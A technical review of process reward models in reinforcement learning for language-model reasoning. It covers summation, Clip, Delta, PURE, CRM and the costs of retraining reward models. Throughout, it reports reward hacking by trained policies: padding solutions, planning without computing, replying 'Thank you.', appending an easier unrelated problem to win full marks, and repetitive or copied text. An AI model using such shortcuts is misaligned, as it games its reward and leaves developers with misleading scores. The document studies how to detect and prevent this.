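The usual remedies for excessive length didn't work well either. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded a correct solution by hand and compared its return with the original's. With a fixed penalty per step, the padded version still had the higher return when they added nonsense steps or repeated a step from the middle. Dividing by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. When they normalised the scores before adding them, as *DeepSeekMath* does, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five. After normalising, below-average steps lower the total,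 but a policy can still gain by adding easy steps that score above the average.

### Clip and Delta

The team then proposed two changes to the scores. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With the threshold at $\eta = 0.85$, the four-step solution earns 0, 0, −0.05 and 0, and the six restatements add nothing. No step can earn more than zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. A very short answer also scores well, because it contains few steps that could fall below the threshold. The separate reward for a correct answer has to offset this advantage.

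Delta replaces each score with its difference from the score of the next step. In a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no reward from the PRM because the final answer already determines its reward. Our four steps now get 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. If we add these rewards from any step before the last onwards, the later scores cancel and leave only that step's own score. The whole solution therefore totals 0.9, the score of the first step, however many steps follow. This means padding can't increase the return of the steps before it. Each step still gets credit for its own score, though, so steps that the PRM overrates can still become more common during training.

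Both changes stopped the collapse, and neither required retraining the PRM. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, against 30.6% without a PRM. The combined version did better than the plain correctness reward on five of six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, when the models always chose their most likely next token. When they sampled at random, it did better on all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

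### Potential-based reward shaping

Delta resembles a much older technique. Suppose a robot earns a point for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping away. It can earn points forever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lack a particular form. That form is

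$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. The robot now loses by stepping away what it gained by stepping closer. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses over a whole rollout add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every finished rollout has a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) spells out for tasks that end, the total depends only on the starting point.

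For a language model, the starting point is the question, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if $\Phi$ is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues proved that no other form of added step reward guarantees that the best policy stays the best without further assumptions about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping. A flat bonus for each step doesn't prevent this, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that it can favour longer runs or later stopping.

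Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, the reverse of the usual order, and its total still includes the first step's score. The policy writes that step and can change its score, so the 1999 guarantee does not cover Delta. The harm should be limited in practice, because the first step's score is at most 1 and a correct answer earned a reward of 5.

Exact shaping also cannot replace known answers, because its guarantee can only protect a reward that comes from another source. If the PRM's potential differences are the only reward, every policy has the same total return and there is nothing to learn.

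Recent work on language models applies the theorem less strictly. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds potential differences within GRPO but treats the theorem only as an argument that the approach is sound, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately departs from the theorem by discounting the potential more heavily after a long segment of reasoning, because the original reward does not penalize verbose answers.

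### Taking the minimum

The best-known alternative to the sum is PURE, a training method that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built around the weakest step. Researchers who rank answers with a PRM often use each answer's lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores. PURE brings the minimum into training. If $w$ is the worst step, the return of step $t$ is

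$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

In the four-step example, the third step is the worst, so the first three steps each have a return of 0.8 and the fourth has 0. Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. The return cannot exceed the highest possible step score, whereas a sum grows with the number of steps.

To avoid rewriting the training code, the team transforms the scores and then adds them as usual:

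$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives low scores more weight, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. PURE uses $T = 0.1$, so the result is a weighted average, not an exact minimum. Our four scores come to 0.85, and the six restatements raise that to 0.89. If the third step had scored 0.1, the results would be 0.101 without the restatements and 0.102 with them. Padding can therefore raise the result slightly when all the scores are close together, but it can't make up for a step that the PRM rates as clearly wrong.

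Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. They then trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, one using rewards from the PRM alone, one using known answers alone, and one using the PRM plus known answers for about 800 of the problems. The table shows each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM alone | All answers, no PRM | PRM and 800 answers |
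|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

A PRM with no access to the known answers matched a program that had all of them. On the 500-problem MATH test, the runs with a PRM also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy, although that comparison doesn't count the compute used to run the PRM.

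Most of the lead of 53.3 over 49.3 comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 contest questions on which the combined run scored 82.5% and the other two runs each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 45.3 for known answers alone. The combination's advantage on the other two models doesn't depend on AMC23.

The methods differ more clearly in their training curves than in their benchmark scores. With ordinary summation, training collapsed at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with 800 known answers added. By step 80 the benchmark average was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum step score, the PRM-only run lasted until step 270, when accuracy on the training problems fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. This eventually happened in every PRM-only experiment. The run that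 used the minimum and the 800 known answers stayed stable.

The benchmark figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so the 49.3 describes a policy that training later ruined.

### The shortcuts that PURE's policies found

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking, each with a different cause.

When step scores were summed, the policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. For example, when asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings that advised which identities to use, but it calculated nothing.

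One of the team's training examples, a nine-step solution, shows how this happens. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and four of the six calculation steps scored below zero. Adding the scores from each step onwards gives the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gives every calculation step a negative return. The update therefore makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, even though the planning led to a wrong answer. With the transformed scores, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest return.

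In an early version of PURE, the baseline, not the PRM, gave the policy an incentive to write each solution as a single step. This version subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts from every step. If that average is 0.2, a four-step solution with a total reward of 0.8 has an advantage of zero at its first step, because the baseline is subtracted four times. A one-step solution with the same total has an advantage of 0.6. The training code used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing them. *Logs of PURE* (2025), the team's published training records, shows the number of steps per answer falling to one. Calculating the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum answer length removed the incentive.

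The PRM-only runs that used the minimum step score ended with the policy answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM cannot detect that nothing will follow such a reply, which was also the problem with the empty sentence that the Qwen PRM scored so highly. Cheng and colleagues consider the problem inevitable with the current design and suggest adding known answers or using a PRM that writes out its judgement in words.

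Checking replies against known answers removed the reward for empty replies but allowed another failure. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training looked healthy until step 360. At step 361, the batch contained long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer-checking program marked as correct, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Wrong answers had been long and repetitive for some time, but they did no harm because training was making them less likely; the damage began when repetitive answers earned a reward.

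The team tried giving no reward to correct answers with a high repetition score, calculated from identical stretches of text. This helped little, because the policy began repeating itself in different words. The PRM did not detect the repetition either, since its training data contained nothing like it.

### Whether summation is the main cause

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of hacking with PRMs. The early collapse and the success of Clip and Delta, which changed only how the scores counted, both support this claim. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the combining rule under otherwise identical settings, but it compared only the minimum and the mean, not the sum.

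In one study, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on five-option medical exam questions without using the answers. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter medical PRM. When the reward was the minimum of the step scores, it settled at about 0.73 to 0.75, and accuracy ended 8.5 points above its starting level. When the reward was the mean, it approached 1.0, and accuracy ended 0.9 points below its starting level. The mean is bounded, so hacking doesn't require an unbounded total. The policy can raise the mean just by adding high-scoring steps to dilute the low-scoring ones.

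In the same experiment, Fan and colleagues gave zero reward to any reply from which a program could not extract an answer. Without this check, a policy scored by its minimum step score could earn a high reward for reasoning that never reached an answer. The check needs no answer key and would have stopped the reply "Thank you.", but it can't stop a policy from writing one safe sentence and guessing an option.

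Other evidence counts against summation as the main cause. According to *Logs of PURE*, ordinary summation was stable when the team supplied answers to all 8,000 problems. The resulting model averaged 51.2, compared with 50.9 for the minimum with the same answers. The paper's claim that summation collapses at the start of training therefore applies to runs with few or no known answers. Every PRM-only run that used the minimum also ended in hacking, as did the Qwen run that scored solutions by their lowest step.

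Summing step scores can still fail when the answers are known, though. Gao, Xu and colleagues had an answer for every training question, but their policy learned to pad its solutions and collapsed. The range of the scores may explain why their result differed from PURE's. Their PRM gave only positive scores, so even a meaningless step raised the total, whereas PURE's PRM could lower the total for a bad step. The two teams also used different PRMs, starting models and training algorithms, so this explanation remains a guess.

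*ScalePRM* (2025) reports how policies exploited several rewards in training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

- When 40% of the reward was the average step score and 60% an overall verdict, the policy wrote more and more steps.
- A reward for the solution's steps as a whole, with no penalties for individual steps, led to one-step solutions.
- With the verdict alone, the policy attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer gave the whole text full marks.

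The last of these did not depend on how step scores were added up. Summing the scores speeds up hacking and rewards padding, but a policy can still exploit PRM errors under every rule tried so far. Taking the minimum removes most of the gain from padding but still rewards responses that say little.

Using the minimum can undervalue good solutions even when the policy doesn't exploit it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Step-GRPO* that it puts too much weight on detours, because one poor step determines a solution's score even if the policy later corrects it. They compared the minimum, mean and maximum with a rule that has no learned parameters and weights each step by its score and position. The maximum hardly improved accuracy. All three simple rules made answers longer during training, while the weighted rule eventually made them shorter.

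Their rule also divides the reward by $\ln(n + e)$ for a solution of $n$ steps. If every step scores perfectly, a one-step solution earns 0.76 and a ten-step solution earns 0.39. On its own, this reward would strongly favour solutions with few steps. Li and colleagues combined it with rewards for the correct answer and the required format, and gave the correct answer the most weight.

### Tying each score to the outcome

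Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keeps the sum and changes what the PRM predicts. A solution enters a "wrong state" at the first step from which it can no longer reach the right answer. The model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters such a state, given that no earlier step did. The probability that a solution of $T$ steps is still sound at the end is then

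$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

Each step earns $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$, and these rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, which is the product rule from the table in logarithmic form. If four steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are −0.11, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.11, and $S$ is 0.58. Padding lowers the policy's total reward. For example, adding six restatements with an error probability of 0.05 each would lower $S$ to 0.43.

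Zhang and colleagues trained the model on *Math-Shepherd*'s labelled solutions. Training raises $S(T)$ for a correct solution, while for a wrong one it lowers $S(T)$ and raises the probability that the first error occurred at the labelled step. An ordinary PRM learns each step's label separately, so its scores need not agree with the final result.

CRM's reward is based on potential-based shaping, with $\log S$ as the potential. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, but CRM's final potential is $\log S(T)$, which varies between solutions. It has to vary because, without known answers, it is the policy's only training signal. CRM is best understood as an outcome reward model that divides its single score among the steps. If it overrates a finished solution, the policy can still exploit the error.

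In the reinforcement learning tests, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

| Reward | Without known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

During training without known answers, the ordinary PRM's reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its responses with repeated lines. In one case it made an arithmetic error in the last step of a solution, started again and then wrote the same heading over and over. CRM's policy did not do this, and its accuracy on MATH improved. It also used phrases such as "let's check" more often, which the team counts as a sign of self-reflection.

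This is the best result so far against DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and some of the benchmarks are tiny. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, CRM scored 43.3% without known answers and 33.3% with them, a difference of three problems. Known answers would be more likely to raise the score than lower it.

It is also unclear why CRM worked. By CRM's definition, a harmless opening sentence is not a wrong state, so a reply that stops there should earn close to zero, the highest reward available. The policy didn't learn to do this. The logarithm alone can't explain why, because when Zhang and colleagues applied it to an ordinary PRM's scores, answers quickly shrank and accuracy on MATH was 71.4%, against 77.8% for CRM. Answers also shrank when they kept CRM's predictions but rewarded each step with $1 - h(t)$. A sum of positive rewards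 should encourage padding, so the simple arithmetic that predicts the main shortcuts well doesn't predict this result.

CRM can also work with fewer step labels. Zhang and colleagues trained it using the position of the first error in varying shares of the wrong solutions, then had it choose the best of 128 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy was 38.2% with no positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them, 55.0% with half and 56.6% with all. The remaining training signal was whether the final answer was right, which a program can easily check.

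## What retraining the reward model involves

To retrain a PRM in the middle of a run, developers have to notice that the policy is exploiting it, collect new rollouts, label their steps, train the PRM on them, test it and resume reinforcement learning with the new scores. DeepSeek did not report how much this costs, but published numbers allow a rough estimate. Labelling is the largest cost that can be calculated from them.

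### Noticing the exploitation

Average reward can rise because the policy is reasoning better or because it is exploiting the PRM. Telling the two apart requires a measure of true success that doesn't come from the PRM.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) documented reward hacking in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player types commands to complete household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A PRM scored each command by estimating how likely the policy was to complete the task from there. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising.

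Choudhury also looked for a warning sign of over-optimisation that didn't require measuring success, which is hard to do at scale for agents. The idea was that PRMs trained on different parts of the data might disagree about behaviour that exploits only one of them. Instead, all their scores rose together, probably because the parts came from the same policy's rollouts, so a situation missing from one part was probably missing from the others. Choudhury left open how to detect over-optimisation reliably without measuring success.

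Detecting reward hacking takes little compute when the task is mathematics with known answers. Testing a policy on 500 held-out problems, with four samples each, takes 2,000 rollouts. At R1-Zero's batch size, 100 updates use 51,200 rollouts, so running the test every 100 updates adds about 4%. Much smaller tests are unreliable, because at a success rate near 50% the standard error is about 8 points with 36 problems, compared with about 2 with 500. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a practitioner's account of runs that broke, mentions a 36-sample test whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. In another of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book concerns rewards computed by programs, so these need an independent test as well as learned scorers.

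Where no answer key exists, people have to judge the outputs, and they can miss the same errors as the reward model. In the summarisation experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons of the current policy's summaries and retraining the reward model on them. With 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

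Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The team suspects that many labellers mainly checked whether a summary matched the source text, because this check is quick. More labels of the same kind could not have corrected this error, since the labels favoured copying.

### Collecting and labelling new rollouts

The new rollouts have to come from the current policy, because earlier data contains few examples of what the policy has just learned to exploit. Training already produces these rollouts, so sampling them adds little cost, but labelling their steps is far more expensive.

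Take one batch of 512 rollouts, each with 20 steps of equal length, and label every step with eight continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does. The number of continuations is

$$512 \times 20 \times 8 = 81{,}920$$

A continuation from step $k$ has to write the remaining $20-k$ steps. If every solution ends up the same length, labelling one rollout takes

$$8 \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{20-k}{20} = 8 \times 9.5 = 76$$

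times as many generated tokens as the rollout itself. The total includes 4,096 empty continuations from final steps, where a program can check the answer directly.

With $m$ continuations per step and $n$ steps, labeling a solution takes $m(n-1)/2$ times as much compute as generating it. Dividing solutions into more steps therefore increases the compute needed to label each one but also yields more labels. Each label still takes about as much compute as $m/2$ full rollouts, or about four when $m$ is eight.

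This gives a rough estimate of the sampling that labelling would require for R1-Zero. One labelled batch contains 10,240 step labels. If developers retrained a PRM 26 times, once every 400 updates, and labelled one batch each time, the labelling would generate 26 × 76 = 1,976 batches' worth of tokens, or 19% of the 10,400 batches in the run. Labelling a dataset the size of PRM800K, with 800,000 labels, for a single retraining would generate about 57% as many tokens as the run.

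DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Even if sampling accounted for that whole cost, the 26 small rounds would cost about $38,000 in total and one large round about $115,000. Labelling would therefore add substantially to the cost of the run, but a company training a model of this size could afford it.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Continuations from a flawed step may run long as the completer tries to recover, and R1-Zero's solutions had room for far more steps than the example. With 100 steps per rollout, the 26 small rounds would roughly double the run's sampling, though they would also produce five times as many labels. A smaller completer would use less compute but give worse labels. Hard labels reduce sampling somewhat because the completer can stop at the first success.

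Choudhury calculated labels from the rollouts themselves, without running separate continuations. Each round collected 10,000 rollouts, with several attempts at the same task, and labeled each command with the average result of all the rollouts that had issued it in the same situation. This works in a text game because attempts often pass through identical situations, whereas two written proofs rarely share their exact wording for more than a line or so.

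Human labels also need quality control. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels for PRM800K but trained on only about 800,000. The rest were for quality control or belonged to tasks that labellers couldn't complete. Lightman and colleagues also mixed 10 to 20 quality-control problems into each round and removed labellers whose work deteriorated. Such checks take time and can delay a run that is waiting for the labels. Ziegler and colleagues found that by the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

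### Mixing old data with new

A PRM retrained only on the latest rollouts can stop penalising errors that it used to penalise. The policy stopped making those errors because the old PRM penalised them, so the new data may contain no examples. If the retrained PRM scores them too highly, the policy can start making them again.

In 2024, Shao and colleagues guarded against this in *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO by mixing 10% historical data into the fresh samples. They didn't compare 10% with other shares.

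*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of reusing old data, though with reward models that score whole answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on preferences between answers. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold model defined true quality. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new proxy was trained from the same starting checkpoint.

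Proxies trained on all the data so far led to the highest gold scores. Training on only the latest round, or on a sample from every round that kept the dataset the same size, worked less well, though both were much better than not retraining. Part of the advantage of using all the data probably came from having more of it, not specifically from keeping examples of old errors.

Retraining on all the data collected so far takes more compute each round. The $k$-th round trains on $k$ batches, so $K$ rounds process $K(K+1)/2$ batches in total. Four rounds process 10 batches instead of 4, and 26 rounds process 351 instead of 26. Wolf and colleagues tried to avoid this by averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models. With their small models, neither method matched training on all the data, but averaging scores came close when the reward model was larger.

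Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even help the policy exploit the reward model. The policy determines which answers the reward model trains on next, but ordinary reinforcement learning ignores that influence. A reward model too small to represent true quality everywhere will fit the kinds of answers the policy now produces, and its errors on other answers can remain or grow. The policy can then move towards the answers that the reward model misjudges.

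Their remedy changes the score $r$ that the policy receives for an answer. With $U$ for the answer's true value and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, a simple version is

$$r - \gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2$$

The squared gradient measures how strongly training on this answer would change its score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, which lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Since $U$ is normally unknown, Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the error from two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model probably still overrates it.

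The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences, and compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, and the version that estimated the error beat it in 55%. These results support the correction more than the diagnosis, because ordinary retraining could lose these comparisons without making the policy worse. The reward model was also unusually limited, since only its final layer was trained. In the team's simulations, a larger reward model made ordinary retraining much safer.

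### Testing the new PRM

Developers can use held-out labels from the latest rollouts to test whether the new PRM detects the current exploit. To test whether it still detects earlier ones, they also need to keep a collection of old exploits and score them again after each retraining.

Finding PRM errors that the policy doesn't yet exploit is harder. One approach that takes little compute is to have the new PRM pick the best answer from larger and larger sets and check whether true accuracy falls. Lightman and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly on the easiest fifth of MATH problems as the number of samples grew, while their PRM's accuracy stayed steady on the same problems. But this search covers only answers the current policy might write, not those it will write after another thousand updates.

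Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not just their averages. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved away from the proxy's training text. A good test result for the proxy is therefore valid only for policies close to the one that produced the test data.

Retraining may also fail to produce a better scorer. In Lightman and colleagues' simulation, which was unstable, repeatedly retraining the PRM used for selection produced reward models no better than those obtained when it stayed fixed. The team retrained the full-size PRM during human labelling, but could not afford to repeat the labelling without retraining for comparison. It still expected retraining to be useful, but acknowledged that it had no concrete evidence.

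### Resuming with a changed reward

A new PRM may rank solutions the same way as the old one but score them on a different scale. If the PRM supplies the whole reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels any change that multiplies every score by the same positive factor or shifts every score by the same amount. If a program also adds 1 to the reward for a correct answer, doubling the spread of the PRM's scores doubles their weight relative to correctness.

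Fixed thresholds also cause problems when the new PRM scores the same steps differently. The Clip rule, for example, penalized each step by the amount its score fell below 0.85. If the old PRM gave sound steps 0.90 and the new one gives them 0.80, each sound step now loses 0.05, and a sound 20-step solution loses a full point. This unintentionally lets the policy raise its reward by writing fewer steps.

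The choice of which rollouts to label can cause such a shift, because a network that predicts probabilities tends to reflect the proportions in its training data. In the first phase of PRM800K, 85.1% of solutions ended in a correct answer. After Lightman and colleagues began choosing persuasive wrong solutions, 13.2% did, while the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%.

With PPO, the value network (the extra network that predicts reward) also becomes outdated when the PRM is retrained. Suppose it predicts 0.8 for a typical solution and the new PRM gives that solution 0.6. The advantage is −0.2, so training makes an ordinary solution less likely until the value network adjusts to the new scores. Normalising advantages across the batch removes a shift that is the same for every problem, but not one that varies between problems.

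GRPO avoids this by calculating its baseline from the current group's scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), which improves a reward model during training, similarly recalibrates the model's value estimate to the group's mean reward.

The switch also has to be timed around when rollouts are scored. R1-Zero sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 updates, so changing the PRM partway through would require scoring the remaining rollouts again. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains a model to write critiques of answers, begins each iteration by updating its learned scorer on human-labelled examples, then uses it to score the rest.

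Developers must then decide which policy to resume from. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Interpolating between the weights of older and newer policies led to steady improvement, but the results remained worse than those from starting with the original policy.

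Restarting policy training from scratch discards everything the policy has learned. For a run like R1-Zero's, repeating most of that training each time the reward model is retrained would cost more than the labels.

Choudhury continued training from the latest policy, and it kept improving. Each round ended when success levelled off, before a serious decline, and a KL penalty kept the new policy close to the one whose rollouts had trained the PRM. Whether developers can keep the policy or have to go back to an older checkpoint may therefore depend on how early they detect reward hacking.

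After the switch to the retrained PRM, the reward curve no longer measures progress. If the average reward was 0.8 under the old PRM and is 0.7 under the new one, the policy may have gotten worse or the new PRM may be stricter. Scoring the same saved rollouts with both PRMs helps distinguish these explanations. Finding out whether retraining improved the policy also requires a second run that starts from the same checkpoint and keeps the old PRM.

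Few teams do the second run needed to isolate the effect of retraining the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* replaced the reference model in its KL penalty whenever it retrained the reward model, so its gains reflect both changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh labels improved news summaries by three points on a standard measure of word overlap, but warned that the difference might be largely noise. They couldn't settle the question because repeating runs with human labellers was too expensive.

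### Memory, scheduling and engineering

A PRM has to run on GPUs during training, whereas a program that checks answers needs no GPU memory for a model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, describes how DeepSeek scheduled both. The GPUs sample rollouts, then load the reward model and the reference model to score them, then load the policy to train it. After each phase, the system moves the models out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase. Answer-checking programs can also be slow, but they run while the GPUs do other work, which hides the delay.

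DeepSeek didn't report how long loading and running the reward model took, but other figures in the supplement show how much a given delay would lengthen training. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or 69 seconds per update. Each sampling phase served 16 updates, so the system would have to load a PRM about once every 18 minutes. If loading and scoring added a minute each time, the run would take about 5% longer.

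The reward models DeepSeek used had the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of another network that size take up 671 gigabytes.

Retraining takes more memory than scoring because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. If a PRM were about as large as the policy and needed regular retraining, it would bring back some of the burden that GRPO avoids by having no value network, though not at every update.

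The engineering burden is harder to estimate. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning as one continuous system. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the team often had to take a part out of the live system to debug it. They recommended working in batches, freezing the reward model while the policy trains, then collecting new labels and retraining the reward model.

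*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls direct retraining at every iteration "computationally prohibitive", which is another reason to retrain in batches. But with long intervals, the policy trains longer against a fixed PRM. In Tiwari and colleagues' run against the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps, so retraining every 400 steps would have been far too late.

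### How much retraining has helped

When researchers have retrained a reward model during reinforcement learning, the first rounds have usually helped. On 134 unseen ALFWorld games, Choudhury's policy succeeded 64.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after three rounds, each with a newly trained PRM. The last round added three wins. Choudhury suspects that the policy was nearing the limit of what a model of its size could do.

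*DeepSeekMath*'s 7-billion-parameter model also improved over two rounds, mostly in the first. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the first-round policy's gold score was negative once its KL divergence passed about 200, but the scores of policies trained against later reward models stayed positive. Most of their methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

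These results suggest that a few rounds can repair much of the damage, but they provide little evidence about a run that needs dozens. Frequent updates don't guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of online RLHF "tank" after some number of batches. Its own method alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and avoided the collapse with a small change to the policy's update rule.

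### Limiting exposure instead of retraining

DeepSeek dealt with the problem in R1 by using learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 updates, when it also introduced general requests. At 512 rollouts per update, these models scored at most 204,800 rollouts, while programs scored more than five million for R1-Zero.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also had the helpfulness model score only the final summary shown to the user, not the reasoning before it. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which the better and worse answers had similar lengths overall, so the model had less opportunity to learn to favor longer answers.

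In a longer run with the helpfulness model, described in DeepSeek's supplement, the reward rose over about 700 updates while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the policy solved fell. The chart's accuracy scale runs only from 28% to 36%, so the loss was probably no more than about eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes it, in general terms, to systematic biases in the reward model.

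The chart is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks, because the helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming skill. Training on general requests could have reduced the policy's programming skill even if the model had measured helpfulness perfectly. A fall in human ratings of helpfulness would have been more direct evidence. Still, DeepSeek noticed the decline in programming skill only because it had a test that didn't depend on the reward model.

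A limit of 400 updates is enough for a final adjustment to tone and usefulness, but it would hardly be enough to train reasoning with a PRM. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, 26 times the limit.

### What step labels change

Developers who use preference-based training have repeatedly retrained reward models for years, which seems to weaken DeepSeek's complaint. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy's answers change, so they collected new preferences from the latest model before each round of tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with reward-model training as a regular stage of the development cycle. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch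 increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests.

So retraining a reward model is clearly practical for a large company, though still expensive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two main challenges of preference data: collecting preferences is costly and complex, and they need to be collected on the current model's answers. Step labels make the task harder in two ways.

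Labelling the steps in a batch of rollouts takes many more model generations than judging the answers in pairs. DeepSeek built the training data for its helpfulness model by having a language model judge each pair four times. A batch of 512 rollouts makes 256 pairs, so this method would take 1,024 judgements. Labelling the steps of the same rollouts takes 81,920 continuations. Reasoning runs also tend to last longer than preference training, so they may need more rounds of retraining.

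Monte Carlo step labels also go out of date if the policy being trained generates the continuations. Suppose two of eight continuations from a step succeed early in training, so the step's label is 0.25. After the policy improves, six might succeed, which would change the label to 0.75 even though the step is the same. A judgement that one answer is better than another doesn't depend on which policy would finish the solution.

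Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep all the old data therefore doesn't apply directly to PRMs with automatic labels. Developers would have to relabel old steps or keep using the original completer. The original completer may give low scores to correct steps on problems that only the improved policy can finish. Human labels of whether a step is correct avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

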